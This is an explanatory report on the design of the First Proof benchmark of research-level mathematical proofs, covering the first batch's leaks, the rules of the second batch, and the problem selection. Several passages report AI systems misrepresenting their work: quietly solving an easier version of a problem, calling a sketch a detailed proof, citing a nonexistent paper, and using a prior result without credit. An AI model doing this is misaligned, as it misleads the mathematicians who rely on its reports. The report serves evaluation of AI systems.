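# How the second First Proof batch was built and graded, June 2026

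## The First Proof project and its first batch, December 2025 to February 2026

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians measure how well AI systems prove new mathematical statements without human help. They give AI systems problems from their own work that they have solved but not yet published, and people who know the field judge the proofs. Eleven mathematicians released the first batch of ten questions on 5 February 2026 as an informal trial open to anyone. Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Rachel Ward (University of Texas at Austin) and Lauren Williams (Harvard), four of the eleven, then organised a second batch under much stricter rules. About 30 specialists graded the work of four AI systems on ten new problems without knowing which system had written what, and the organisers published the results on 10 June 2026.

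Most of the second batch's rules address problems with the first batch or questions about it that nobody could settle afterwards. The idea for the project took shape at a meeting in early December 2025 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the whole mass of dough ferments before the baker shapes it into loaves. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the team's ten questions as a similarly preliminary effort that might lead to a proper benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) some months later. The team had no funding for the work, and none of its members was employed by an AI company or consulted for one.

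### What a research problem is, and who can grade it

In the project's sense, a research-level problem is one that a mathematician ran into during other work and had to solve to continue. Most of the ten questions are lemmas, smaller statements proved on the way to a larger theorem and seldom published alone. Question 6, from Daniel Spielman of Yale, is among the easier ones to state. Each vertex i of a graph with vertex set V is given a number x_i, and (x_i − x_j)² is summed over all the edges. A set S of vertices is ε-light if, for every choice of numbers, the edges inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set of at least cε|V| vertices.

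The test starts after somebody has found the question and the language in which to ask it. Abouzaid and his co-authors said that this is the last and best-specified stage of research, and that their test leaves out choosing questions and inventing theories, which many mathematicians regard as the more important part.

Proofs are hard to grade because a true statement may have several quite different proofs, so somebody has to read each one. FrontierMath, a well-known benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this difficulty by asking only questions whose answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, which a computer can compare with the stored solution. However, a correct answer can come from a bad argument or no argument.

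The contributors' comments on the AI answers show that the reader also has to know the subject. In Question 2, Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked for a single function W that works for every representation π of a certain kind. In some runs the model constructed a W that depended on π, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution, and it did not always mention the change. In Question 3, Williams asked for a random process (a Markov chain) with a prescribed long-run distribution, and ruled out any process whose transition rates are described by the polynomials that define the distribution. The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that produces a process for any distribution by using the distribution's own formula in the rates, so they contained no false statements but were trivial. On Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago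 found that the AI proofs relied on a false lemma. In his one-line counterexample, a shift of the real line has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number, a quantity the lemma ties to fixed points, is −1.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested whether another AI model could do the grading, using 21 AI-written proofs of First Proof questions, of which experts had found 11 sound and 10 flawed. Asked directly for a verdict, GPT-5.4 accepted on average 2.33 of the flawed proofs and rejected 2.67 of the sound ones. A more elaborate procedure, which made the model write out the justification of every step, accepted none of the flawed proofs but still rejected three of the sound ones, mostly because the model did not recognize conventions that specialists leave unstated. The sample is small, and Sun chose most of the flawed proofs because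 their errors were unambiguous, so the figures probably overstate how accurate automatic grading is. A computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI attached Lean certificates to its results on ten open problems in August 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). First Proof, however, asked for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, written to the standard of a journal.

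To judge such a proof, a journal editor sends the manuscript to one or more specialists, called referees, who check whether the argument holds, is new and credits earlier work. The referees recommend accepting the paper, asking for revisions or rejecting it, and the editor decides. Minor revisions are repairs the author can easily make. Major revisions mean that the strategy may be sound but the proof needs substantial work, and the referee will want to see the revised version. The first batch had no comparable procedure, but the second borrowed this one, with a four-step scale of verdicts.

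### Ten questions and a public week

In designing the first batch, the team worried most about contamination, which occurs when the answer to a test problem, or something close to it, is in a model's training data or available to it online. A contaminated problem tests a model's ability to search rather than to prove, and current systems search well even when the source uses different terminology. The team therefore used questions whose answers, as far as it knew, had never appeared on the internet, in a talk or in any other public forum. This let the team leave web access on, as a working mathematician would, but it also meant that each question could be used only once.

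Over a few weeks, the team tried roughly 20 candidate questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. A question qualified if the AI output did not reveal an earlier answer that the team had missed, if a one-page statement was enough for the model to restate the problem in its own words, and if the contributor agreed to release a proof of about five pages on schedule. The team set the five-page limit because of what public systems could then produce. The batch includes one question each from ten of the eleven team members.

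On 4 and 5 February the team tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on the final ten problems. One version of the prompt warned that the answer might not be on the internet, and the other asked the model not to search the internet. The tests were one-shot, meaning the team did not repeat queries or send follow-up prompts, though it expected that some further prompting would have helped.

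Two answers were correct, those to Questions 9 and 10, as Howlett (2026) reported for *Scientific American* in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. That count is strict. On Question 5, from Andrew Blumberg of Columbia, the best answers had the right definition and the right theorem, but the proof was sketchy or garbled in places (a worse run cited a paper that does not exist). On Abouzaid's own Question 8, the models found the correct argument near each corner of a surface but failed to glue the pieces together properly. Abouzaid thought the gap could be closed with a good deal of computation. Referees might well have disagreed about both answers, depending on how strict they were, and the first batch had no rule for resolving such disagreements.

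On 5 February the team published the questions and posted its own proofs in encrypted form, so that nobody could read them and the team could not quietly change them. It released the readable proofs just before midnight, Pacific time, on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The project's website asked for autonomous solutions, in which the AI relied on no human for mathematical ideas or even for help isolating the core of the problem. The team also asked entrants to share complete transcripts, but it enforced neither request.

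The entries varied accordingly. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) logs one of them. Over about 48 hours, a man named Joe directed two copies of Anthropic's Claude, with OpenAI's Codex checking their work, and recorded Question 10 as solved within half an hour. Some other entries seemed to Howlett to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. Williams asked him how one can judge, once people are involved, how much of the work is human and how much is AI. Correctness was no easier to settle. Specialists who had the time and interest examined the proofs for errors on a public message board on the chat service Zulip.

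### How the answers leaked

The contamination safeguards had a gap before the public week began, because the team's tests required showing its questions to the companies' models. The team switched off the setting that lets a company train on a user's queries, but Google still kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the team read the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat longer if it had removed the chat's link to the user, and Google could keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it. The final tests took place on 4 and 5 February, so OpenAI kept its copies past the end of the public week. The companies held the questions and their own models' attempts, but not the contributors' proofs, so at worst somebody inside a company could have had a few weeks' head start. This opportunity is not evidence that anyone took it, but outsiders could not rule it out.

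Three of the questions turned out to be contaminated in a more ordinary way, through material that was already public.

Question 1, from Martin Hairer of EPFL and Imperial College London, was whether shifting Φ⁴₃, a probability measure from quantum field theory, by a smooth function preserves which events have probability zero. It does not. The original and shifted measures are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under one measure and zero under the other. Hairer had earlier posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. OpenAI's model found and quoted the sketch but wrongly described it as a detailed proof. This contamination gave the model the correct conclusion, which would have been enough on a yes-or-no benchmark, but it did not help here because the test required a proof.

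The other two cases were more damaging. Joe Kileel of the University of Texas at Austin contributed Question 9, the fourth-order version of a third-order theorem that Kileel had published with two co-authors in 2024. Howlett wrote that a nearly identical proof already existed. Kileel's comment was milder, saying that the AI answer built the same algebraic relations as Kileel's solution but proved their properties by a different route, and that a model that located and understood the 2024 paper would have had "a warm-start". The best answer came from a run in which the team had asked the model not to search the web, but the 2024 paper could easily have been in its training data.

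Question 10 came from Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician who runs the consultancy MathSci.ai. It asks for an efficient way to solve a very large system of linear equations that arises in fitting data with missing entries. The AI answer was better than Kolda's and required less computation. It relied on an observation that Kolda had not made, and it gave no source. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda recalls becoming suspicious only because two different systems gave such similar answers. A web search then found the main idea in a 2016 preprint.

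Both questions that the team's own runs answered correctly therefore had closely related results in the literature. This does not mean that the models copied their answers. The proof for Question 9 was new at least to Kileel, and finding a relevant forgotten preprint is useful to a mathematician. But these two results were the weakest evidence that a model can prove something without a lead from the literature. They also expose a weakness in the screening. The team had excluded questions for which a model revealed an earlier answer, but this did not catch models that used an earlier result without citing it, which is how Question 10 got into the batch.

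### What the companies submitted

The team had not expected the AI companies to take the exercise so seriously. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time, as the official answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them, on Questions 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. Before the day was over, mathematicians had pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had lowered the number to five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had withdrawn its claim for Question 2 because of the official commentary and mathematicians' later findings, and it described several of the remaining attempts as still under review.

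It is hard to say how much of this was the model's own work. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training and improved over the week, so the answers came from different versions of it. James Lee, a researcher at the company, said it solved Questions 9 and 10 at the first attempt, Question 6 later, and Question 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful earlier. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some questions used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

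The round-up in Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) is more specific. It quotes one of OpenAI's prompts for Question 6, which began, "Try using a BSS barrier type argument." BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, and Spielman set the question. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a reason to look for faults, but the objection is sound. Such a hint narrows a very large search, and knowing where to look is often the hardest part of a proof. In his introduction to Kolda's essay, the mathematician Michael Harris said OpenAI's human input was strictly against the project's rules. OpenAI later devised a prompting method meant to avoid these interventions, but it had tried the method on only one of the proofs when The Stack published *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. It had also kept no clear transcripts of the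 original exchanges that would let an outsider work out who contributed what.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a harness, which is software that calls one or more AI models many times to draft, check and revise an answer. One part of Aletheia generates a candidate proof, another looks for faults in it, and they repeat these steps until the proof passes or the time runs out. Feng, Jung and colleagues pasted in the questions unchanged and did not alter the mathematics afterwards (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). They e-mailed their solutions to the First Proof team at 11:07 p.m. on 13 February, 52 minutes before the official answers appeared, and Abouzaid later publicly confirmed receipt.

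Aletheia answered six questions and returned nothing on the other four. This was by design, because its makers think mathematicians would prefer fewer answers that they can trust. Feng and colleagues claim all six as solved, but they ran two versions of the harness, on different underlying models, and counted the better result for each question. One version answered four questions correctly. It failed on Question 7, where it used a rule about Euler characteristics outside the conditions in which it holds, and its proof for Question 8 was inadequate. The other version answered five correctly, if Question 8 is allowed, and misread a technical term in Question 5. A single run would therefore have scored four or five, and experts had to choose between the two versions to reach six, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the first batch's rules did not seem to forbid selection by experts,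 and that it offers a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability.

They also had to define "correct" themselves, and settled on publishable after minor revisions. The experts they consulted were unanimous on five of the questions. For Question 8, they eventually asked seven people, and five said the answer met this standard. None of the seven had found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague or sketchy, and they disagreed about whether filling in the details would count as a minor revision.

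The table compares the companies' results with those from the First Proof team's one-shot tests. The results come from reports by OpenAI and by Feng and colleagues, and from the contributors' comments.

| Question and contributor | First Proof team's best run | OpenAI, position on 20 February | Aletheia, better of two: experts judging it correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Hairer | Wrong; cited a sketch as a proof | Not among the five | No answer |
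| 2, Nelson | Wrong at the key step | Claim withdrawn | 4 of 4 |
| 3, Williams | Trivial construction | Not among the five | No answer |
| 4, Srivastava | Wrong | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5, Blumberg | Right theorem, patchy proof | Probably correct | 4 of 4 |
| 6, Spielman | No proof | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7, Weinberger | Relied on a false lemma | Not among the five | 3 of 3 |
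| 8, Abouzaid | Gap in the gluing step | Not among the five | 5 of 7 |
| 9, Kileel | Essentially correct | Probably correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10, Kolda | Correct, source not cited | Probably correct | 2 of 2 |

Later accounts have mostly not revised these numbers. Sun treats OpenAI's proofs for Questions 4 and 6 as settled and correct, and its proof for Question 2 as flawed. The November survey *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* still lists about five correct solutions for OpenAI and six for Aletheia. Together, the two lists cover every question except 1 and 3, which would make eight solved. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, published by Harvard, is more cautious and credits the AI systems collectively with at least six.

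The scores ranged from two to eight out of ten, too wide a spread for such a short test, and better models explain only part of it. The two correct answers came from public systems in a single run. The six came from a harness that made two attempts and had an expert choose between them, and the five came from an unreleased model with human help. Different people also graded the results. Google DeepMind recruited its own assessors, some of them partly affiliated with Google, while OpenAI relied on unnamed experts and feedback from the message board. The scores were therefore not comparable as measures of what AI could prove without help in February 2026.

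### Three promises for the second batch

The organisers drew much the same conclusion. Moskowitz reports that they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes could not tell how much of the work the AI had done. They announced a second batch on 14 March 2026 and committed to three changes.

They would verify autonomy by running every test themselves, so that no entrant could prompt or nudge its system or select among its answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the first batch's autonomy as "not verified" and the second's as "near-guaranteed". They would also replace the message board with formal refereeing, in which at least two specialists would report on each proof without knowing which system had produced it. Contributors would screen their candidate problems only under zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store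 queries, so that testing a problem on a model would no longer leave a copy with the company.

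## Finding and choosing the ten problems, March to May 2026

In the *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) of 14 March, First Proof's organisers said they would select problems from March to May and run the AI systems around the beginning of June, and that mathematicians would grade the proofs later that month. They invited any mathematician with a suitable problem to write to them, and gave companies and academic teams until 14 April to put an AI system forward. They also planned a smaller, separate set of problems that the public could try once the formal results were out.

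In February, the people running the trial had supplied all ten questions from their own work. For the second batch, the call brought in ten questions from 17 mathematicians who had not belonged to the first team. The four organisers now acted as editors of the benchmark and supplied no questions, so no editor would have to rule on answers to their own question.

The editors looked for problems across a wide range of fields and places, though mostly in the United States for logistical reasons, according to Abouzaid and colleagues' account of the second batch. They wanted problems that required a nonstandard insight and that the contributor had already proved in at most eight pages, up from a limit of about five in February. They also required that the proof had never appeared on the internet or in any other public forum.

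This last condition covers only the proof, so the question could already be public. *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* (Milojević and Sudakov, 2026), the paper behind Problem 3, cites an earlier post on the public website Math StackExchange that contains the same question.

### What the contributors agreed to

Each contributor had to submit a complete proof with accurate references to the literature. Contributors were not to discuss the problems with any AI system until the editors announced them, except in a controlled environment with zero data retention. This rule was a response to the data retention in the first batch. It relied on trusting the contributors, since the editors describe no way of checking whether they followed it.

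Contributors also confirmed that they would not work for an AI company, as employees or consultants, at any time from March to September 2026. In her first-hand account, *First Proof, Second Proof*, Anna Gilbert, who prepared one of the candidate problems, compares the worry behind this rule to concerns about drug companies that sponsor research or even design the trials. She writes that the participants also debated whether to pay people who supply problems. Mathematicians tend to think of problems as belonging to the community, but a stock of unpublished problems with proofs is valuable data for a company that trains models.

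The First Proof Foundation, a nonprofit newly registered by the organisers, accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and used them to help pay for creating the problems and assessing the answers. None of the money went to the editors or the foundation's directors. An unrestricted donation gives the donor no say over the problems, but OpenAI still helped pay for a test of its own model. The contributors had accepted a stricter separation from AI companies than this.

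The last requirement was a pre-registered statement. In experimental science, researchers pre-register their expectations by recording them before they see a result, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards. Here, each contributor wrote a short account, for a general audience of mathematicians, of what was new in the argument, how the proof went and how hard the problem was. They could indicate the difficulty by, for example, giving the time it had taken to solve the problem. Without such a record, once an AI system had solved a problem, its contributor could claim that it had been easy.

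The statements predate the main test, but at least one seems to draw on earlier use of the models. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer, who set Problem 9, mention in theirs that Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT can already give one special case of the answer.

### The April workshop and the preliminary AI test

In April, the Simons Institute in Berkeley hosted a workshop to create the problems. Gilbert wrote down her impressions during the workshop and published them, lightly edited, on the day the results came out. She recalls about 20 candidate questions from a group of people from different subfields. The team wanted to know whether each problem was "broken", meaning a current model could solve it or come close. They also looked at how the models approached each problem and whether failed attempts were roughly on the right track.

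The participants rephrased and adjusted their questions to get the most out of the models, and one found that the models could solve his problem once it was suitably phrased. A problem that survives only because its wording confuses a model would be a poor test of the model's mathematical ability, so this step made the screening fairer as well as stricter.

The preliminary AI test ran from 23 to 30 April, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. The contributors queried ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 (at the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards queries to many companies' models, with zero data retention and a 30-minute limit. First Proof paid for the usage.

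The editors wanted high confidence that each problem was comprehensible to a language model, that a standard approach would not be enough to solve it, and that no closely related proof in the literature would supply the answer. The first and third criteria resemble the February screening. The second was new, since in February a candidate that a model could solve by itself was still eligible.

Two candidate problems were dropped at this stage, both because of the third point. The model's response immediately reduced one of them to a result in the literature. The other was removed at its author's request, after what Abouzaid and colleagues call an "LLM-search" found a reference from which the result followed quickly. Gilbert's colleague with the solvable problem may have written one of these two, but this isn't stated in either account. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into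 the benchmark.

The editors did not screen the problems with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the most capable model that OpenAI offered to the public, because it was not available with zero data retention. Using it would have left copies of the problems with OpenAI about a month before the test. The editors chose secrecy over a more thorough screening, so nobody knew how well ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would do on the ten problems. Three of the four systems in the main test would run on that model and would have far more than 30 minutes to work.

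The two accounts also seem to conflict on whether the models could search the web. Gilbert remembers that the versions with zero data retention made no web queries and invented references. The participants discussed whether the lack of web access made the proofs more likely to be correct, and Gilbert compares working without the web to telling students to stay out of the library for a couple of weeks and try the problem themselves. In the editors' account, however, a search by a language model found the reference that eliminated one problem.

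Both can be true, because a model without web access may remember a paper from its training data, and the author can then look it up. Somebody may also have run a separate search under other settings. Whether the models could search matters for the third point on the editors' list. If none of them could during the preliminary test, the check for nearby proofs relied on what they remembered and could have missed a recent or obscure paper.

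### Refereeing the human proofs and making the selection

Each contributor's own proof also went to one expert, suggested by the contributor, who refereed it for clarity and correctness. Some contributors revised their solutions in response. According to Gilbert, the plan was for professional mathematicians to do the refereeing a few weeks before the main test, without exposure to language models.

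A benchmark needs this step because a wrong reference solution can mislead graders. If a contributor's flawed proof concludes that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes when it is no, every sound AI proof will at first look like a failure. Still, one reader chosen by the contributor was a lighter check than the two or more blind referees who would read each AI proof.

The editors then picked ten problems for the benchmark and a smaller group for the public experiment that would start on 17 June. They aimed for a balance of fields, geographic locations, and levels of difficulty and novelty as the contributors perceived them. The ten could therefore include problems that had taken an afternoon as well as problems that had taken months.

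Every problem except Problem 3 had at least one contributor at an American institution, though other contributors worked in Warsaw, Zurich, Berlin, Paris and Montreal. The problems range from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, but about half have a combinatorial or discrete flavour.

Gilbert's own problem, a mixture of probability and graph theory, ended up in the public group. In the preliminary test, the models had struggled with one important step in the discrete part of the proof. Between the workshop and the main test, OpenAI announced a series of results in combinatorics, including solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. Gilbert writes that, at this pace, the remaining step seemed likely to become easy for the models soon.

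She presents this as background to the decision and does not quote the editors' reasons. The published criteria do not include a forecast of what models would soon be able to do, and a surplus of combinatorics problems among the candidates would explain the choice equally well. If the forecast did influence the choice, the editors were screening out problems they expected models to solve soon, as well as those that April's models could already solve.

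### The ten problems

The table lists the ten problems in rough paraphrase. The estimates in the last column come from the contributors' pre-registered statements.

| Problem and field | Contributors | Task | Contributors' estimate of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Dariusz Kalociński, Theodore Slaman | Decide whether all symmetries of a countable structure can be effectively definable when no single finite list of its elements serves for all of them | Several days |
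| 2, discrete geometry | Richard Schwartz | Prove that √3 is the limiting length of a Möbius band of width 1 made from triangles under certain stretching rules | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows Schwartz's earlier theorem, perhaps years for anyone else |
| 3, discrete probability | Aleksa Milojević, Benny Sudakov | Find the values of p for which a weighted sum of coin tosses reaches its mean with probability at least p | Hard to judge |
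| 4, metric geometry | Larry Guth | Prove limits on the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes when a certain kind of map between them enlarges no area | About two weeks, at a third of working time |
| 5, stochastic partial differential equations | Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly, Lorenzo Zambotti | Decide whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular extra term has at most one long-run distribution | Four to five weeks |
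| 6, lattice theory | Joshua Greene, Duncan McCoy | Prove that a lattice built from a certain kind of weighted tree has a vertex that cannot be split in a certain way | Four to five months |
| 7, combinatorial topology | Sucharit Sarkar | Decide whether a space built from pairings of the letters in a word can always shrink to a point | A few hours |
| 8, matroids and tropical geometry | Sam Payne, Jidong Wang | Decide whether an order-reversing symmetry of a matroid extends to a larger ordered set | Within reach of an advanced graduate student |
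| 9, algebraic combinatorics | Sylvie Corteel, John Lentfer | Find out what certain coefficients attached to an algebra count | Proof not too long once one knows a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | Prove a structural property of algebras assembled along a graph | Two to three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student |

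The problems differ in how much of the answer they state. Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10 state the conclusion and ask for a proof. Problems 1, 5, 7 and 8 are yes-or-no questions, so a solver must first decide which answer is correct. Payne and Wang treat this as a separate step. For Problem 8, they estimated a 60–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would both recognize that the answer is yes and construct the required map, and a 40–50% chance that it would give a clear and correct verification that the map works. Problems 3 and 9 are more open because the solver must also find the form of the answer.

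The difficulty estimates are hard to compare. Some contributors reported the time they had spent, some considered how a graduate student would fare, and Payne and Wang also considered how an AI system would. The reported times also measure different things. Greene and McCoy's four to five months covered two efforts, in 2020 and 2023, on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, the larger question from which Problem 6 comes. Mattingly noted that Problem 5 had needed the right mix of people, because some of the group had the idea for the proof and others knew how to establish the estimates it required. Problem 1 had taken its contributors days, but a referee thought it would take a few hours for an expert who knew certain recent papers well.

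Problem 7 shows that a problem people solve quickly may still be hard for a machine. Sarkar and two co-authors took about an hour to prove that their space is 1-connected, meaning that it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove the next property of this kind. When that failed, they looked for a counterexample and, to their disappointment, found one immediately. Sarkar thinks the hard part is understanding the definition, which appears to be completely new. Once a reader understands it, the rest is fairly easy. A language model cannot safely rely on similar definitions it has seen, so a problem that took only a few hours was a reasonable choice for the batch.

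Two other problems were borderline under the third aim of the preliminary test. The screening excluded answers that a model could look up, but in both cases it left a published argument that a model could adapt. Problem 2 is a variant of a famous problem about paper Möbius bands, open for almost 50 years, that Schwartz had recently solved. He changed the kind of map involved so that nobody could apply the published theorem directly. An AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that the earlier paper was relevant, understand its argument and translate it. Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Problem 10 asks for an analogue of a 2024 proof about groups, though carrying the argument over to von Neumann algebras takes real work.

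### Problem 3 as a worked example

Problem 3 needs the least background. Take some coins, each of which independently shows 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Give coin i a weight w_i that is not negative, choose the weights so that they add up to 1, and let X be the total weight of the coins that show 1. The average value of X is then p. The problem asks for which values of p the inequality

Pr[X ≥ p] ≥ p

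holds for every choice of weights. In words, X should reach its own average with probability at least p.

No lower bound better than p is possible in general, because with a single coin of weight 1, X reaches p only when the coin shows 1, which happens with probability p. The question is whether some other choice of weights makes the probability that X reaches p smaller than p.

For p = 0.4, three equal weights do worse. X can then be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three coins show 1. The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288, and the probability of all three is 0.4³ = 0.064. The sum, 0.352, is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails.

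The same three coins break the inequality for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. When p is at most 1/3, one coin showing 1 is enough, and at p = 1/3 this happens with probability 19/27, or about 0.70. As soon as p exceeds 1/3, two coins have to show 1, and the probability drops to about 0.26.

For p between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights give a counterexample, because both coins must show 1, which happens with probability p², and p² is smaller than p. The claim holds at p = 1/2 because X and 1 − X have the same distribution, so X is at least 1/2 at least half the time. The cases p = 0 and p = 1 are trivial.

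The remaining range, from 0 to 1/3, is the hard part. Milojević and Sudakov credit Noga Alon and three co-authors with an elegant proof for p = 1/n, where n is a whole number, which came out of work on information leakage in games. To go further, Milojević and Sudakov connected the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement from the 1980s about sums of real numbers. It says that if n numbers add up to zero and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the ways to choose k of them have a nonnegative sum. The fraction is exactly k/n when one number is positive and the rest are equal negative numbers, because the choices with a nonnegative sum are then the ones that include the positive number.

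Suppose p = k/n. Suppose also that we throw each weight independently into one of n boxes, with every box equally likely, and then choose k boxes at random. Each weight is in a chosen box with probability k/n = p, independently of the others, so the total weight in the chosen boxes has the same distribution as X.

Subtracting 1/n from the weight in each box gives n numbers that add up to zero, because the weights added up to 1. The k chosen boxes hold a total weight of at least k/n = p exactly when their new numbers add up to at least zero. By the conjecture, this happens for at least a fraction k/n = p of the choices, however the weights have landed, which gives the inequality. A limiting argument extends the result to irrational p.

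The conjecture is only partly proved. Pokrovskiy (2013), in *A linear bound on the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi Conjecture*, proved it when n is at least 10⁴⁶ times k. For Problem 3, where p = k/n, this gave the contributors a proof for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

They suspected that the inequality holds all the way up to 1/3. A full proof of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture would take them only to 1/4, because it requires n to be at least 4k. A version with 3k in place of 4k is false. However, in the known counterexamples all but three of the n numbers are positive, whereas in the box argument no more of them can be positive than there are coins, even if one makes n and k very large. Milojević and Sudakov therefore conjecture that a restricted version survives down to about 3k, which would be enough. (Three other mathematicians pointed out an issue with the original statement of this version.)

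No one therefore knew a complete answer to the question as posed, "for which values of p", and the contributors said so in their statement before the test. They suspected that settling the whole range might be about as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which remains unsolved after almost 40 years of serious attempts. They rated their own result as a nice note rather than a fundamental breakthrough. Noticing the connection, which takes wide knowledge of the area, was more important than the box argument. Sudakov was well placed to notice it because he had published on the conjecture with Alon and Hao Huang in 2012.

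Ling (2026), in *On Samuels' Conjecture*, has since proved a conjecture from the 1960s that gives the smallest possible probability that a sum of independent nonnegative random quantities stays below a threshold, when only their averages are known. Milojević and Sudakov had discussed this conjecture as closely related to their problem but saw no immediate route from one to the other. Ling's theorem requires the threshold to be larger than the sum of the averages, whereas in Problem 3 the two are equal. It also gives a lower bound on the probability of staying below the threshold, and Problem 3 needs an upper bound.

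## Running the AI systems, 28 May to 1 June 2026

In February the entrants ran their own systems, and nobody could check how much people had helped. For the second batch, First Proof ran every system itself. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid explained that if First Proof did not run a model closed to the public, "it's not clear what we're testing".

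The companies' systems had also done much better in February than public ones. Public models had solved two problems in the team's own tests, and outsiders who linked several public models together had added only one more. The companies might have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help. First Proof could rule out human help by running the tests itself.

### Who could enter

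Abouzaid and colleagues set five conditions. An entry had to be code that called AI models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The models had to be available to the public by 28 May 2026. The code had to take in all ten problems, work on them in one shot and return its answers within 24 hours. It had to log its tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The log had to include tokens used for reasoning before answering, but there was no limit on the total. First Proof had to be free to publish the outputs, logs and code on 10 June.

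The fifth condition was that a system should perform about as well as the best public models do when asked once. The editors do not say how they checked this. The condition presumably spared the referees some work, since every weak entry would have given them up to ten more bad proofs to read.

A few lines of code that sent each problem to a public model with a fixed prompt also met the definition, so a company could enter its model without building a harness. OpenAI was the only company to do so. The other three entries came from universities, and First Proof asked foundations for money to test them.

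### From the problem file to a twelve-page proof

All the systems received the ten problems in the same file. For each system, First Proof rented a fresh machine with eight virtual processors and 64 GB of memory from Amazon's cloud service. This is modest hardware, but the AI models themselves ran on their providers' computers. The organisers copied the entrant's code and the problem file onto the machine, built a container (a closed-off software environment holding everything the code needs) and started it.

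The code inside the container could connect to the internet to call the models and fetch a limited amount of other material, such as PDFs of papers. The machine accepted incoming connections only from the operator's IP address. When the code finished or the 24 hours ran out, First Proof collected the outputs and logs and shut the machine down. Renting the machines cost less than $35 in total.

Each answer had to be a separate document in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. The limit was 12 pages, compared with eight for the contributors' own proofs. The documents were supposed to compile without changes, though the organisers tried to repair minor formatting errors. Moskowitz reports that the people running the tests knew the systems only as A, B, C and D, but the code must have given them some clues.

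Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of the systems "near-guaranteed" and do not explain the "near". They may have added it because code that can open outgoing connections could in principle send a problem to a person and wait for the answer. Entrants also supplied the API keys, the passwords that give access to a paid account, so First Proof did not necessarily control the accounts through which the problems passed. Anyone can now search the published code and logs for suspicious connections, which makes this kind of cheating risky.

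The logs cannot show what happened on the providers' computers. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework. First Proof could see only its inputs and outputs. No account of the test reports any interference, but the organisers could not have detected it on the providers' computers.

### The four systems

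| System | Team | Main model | Input and output tokens, millions | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 289.2 and 18.9 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| B, UCLA Moonshot Harness | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 39.5 and 20.1 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1.1 and 0.5 | $117 | 5.8 hours, without Problem 6 |
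| D, Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9 and 78.4 | $1,014, imputed | 7.8 hours |

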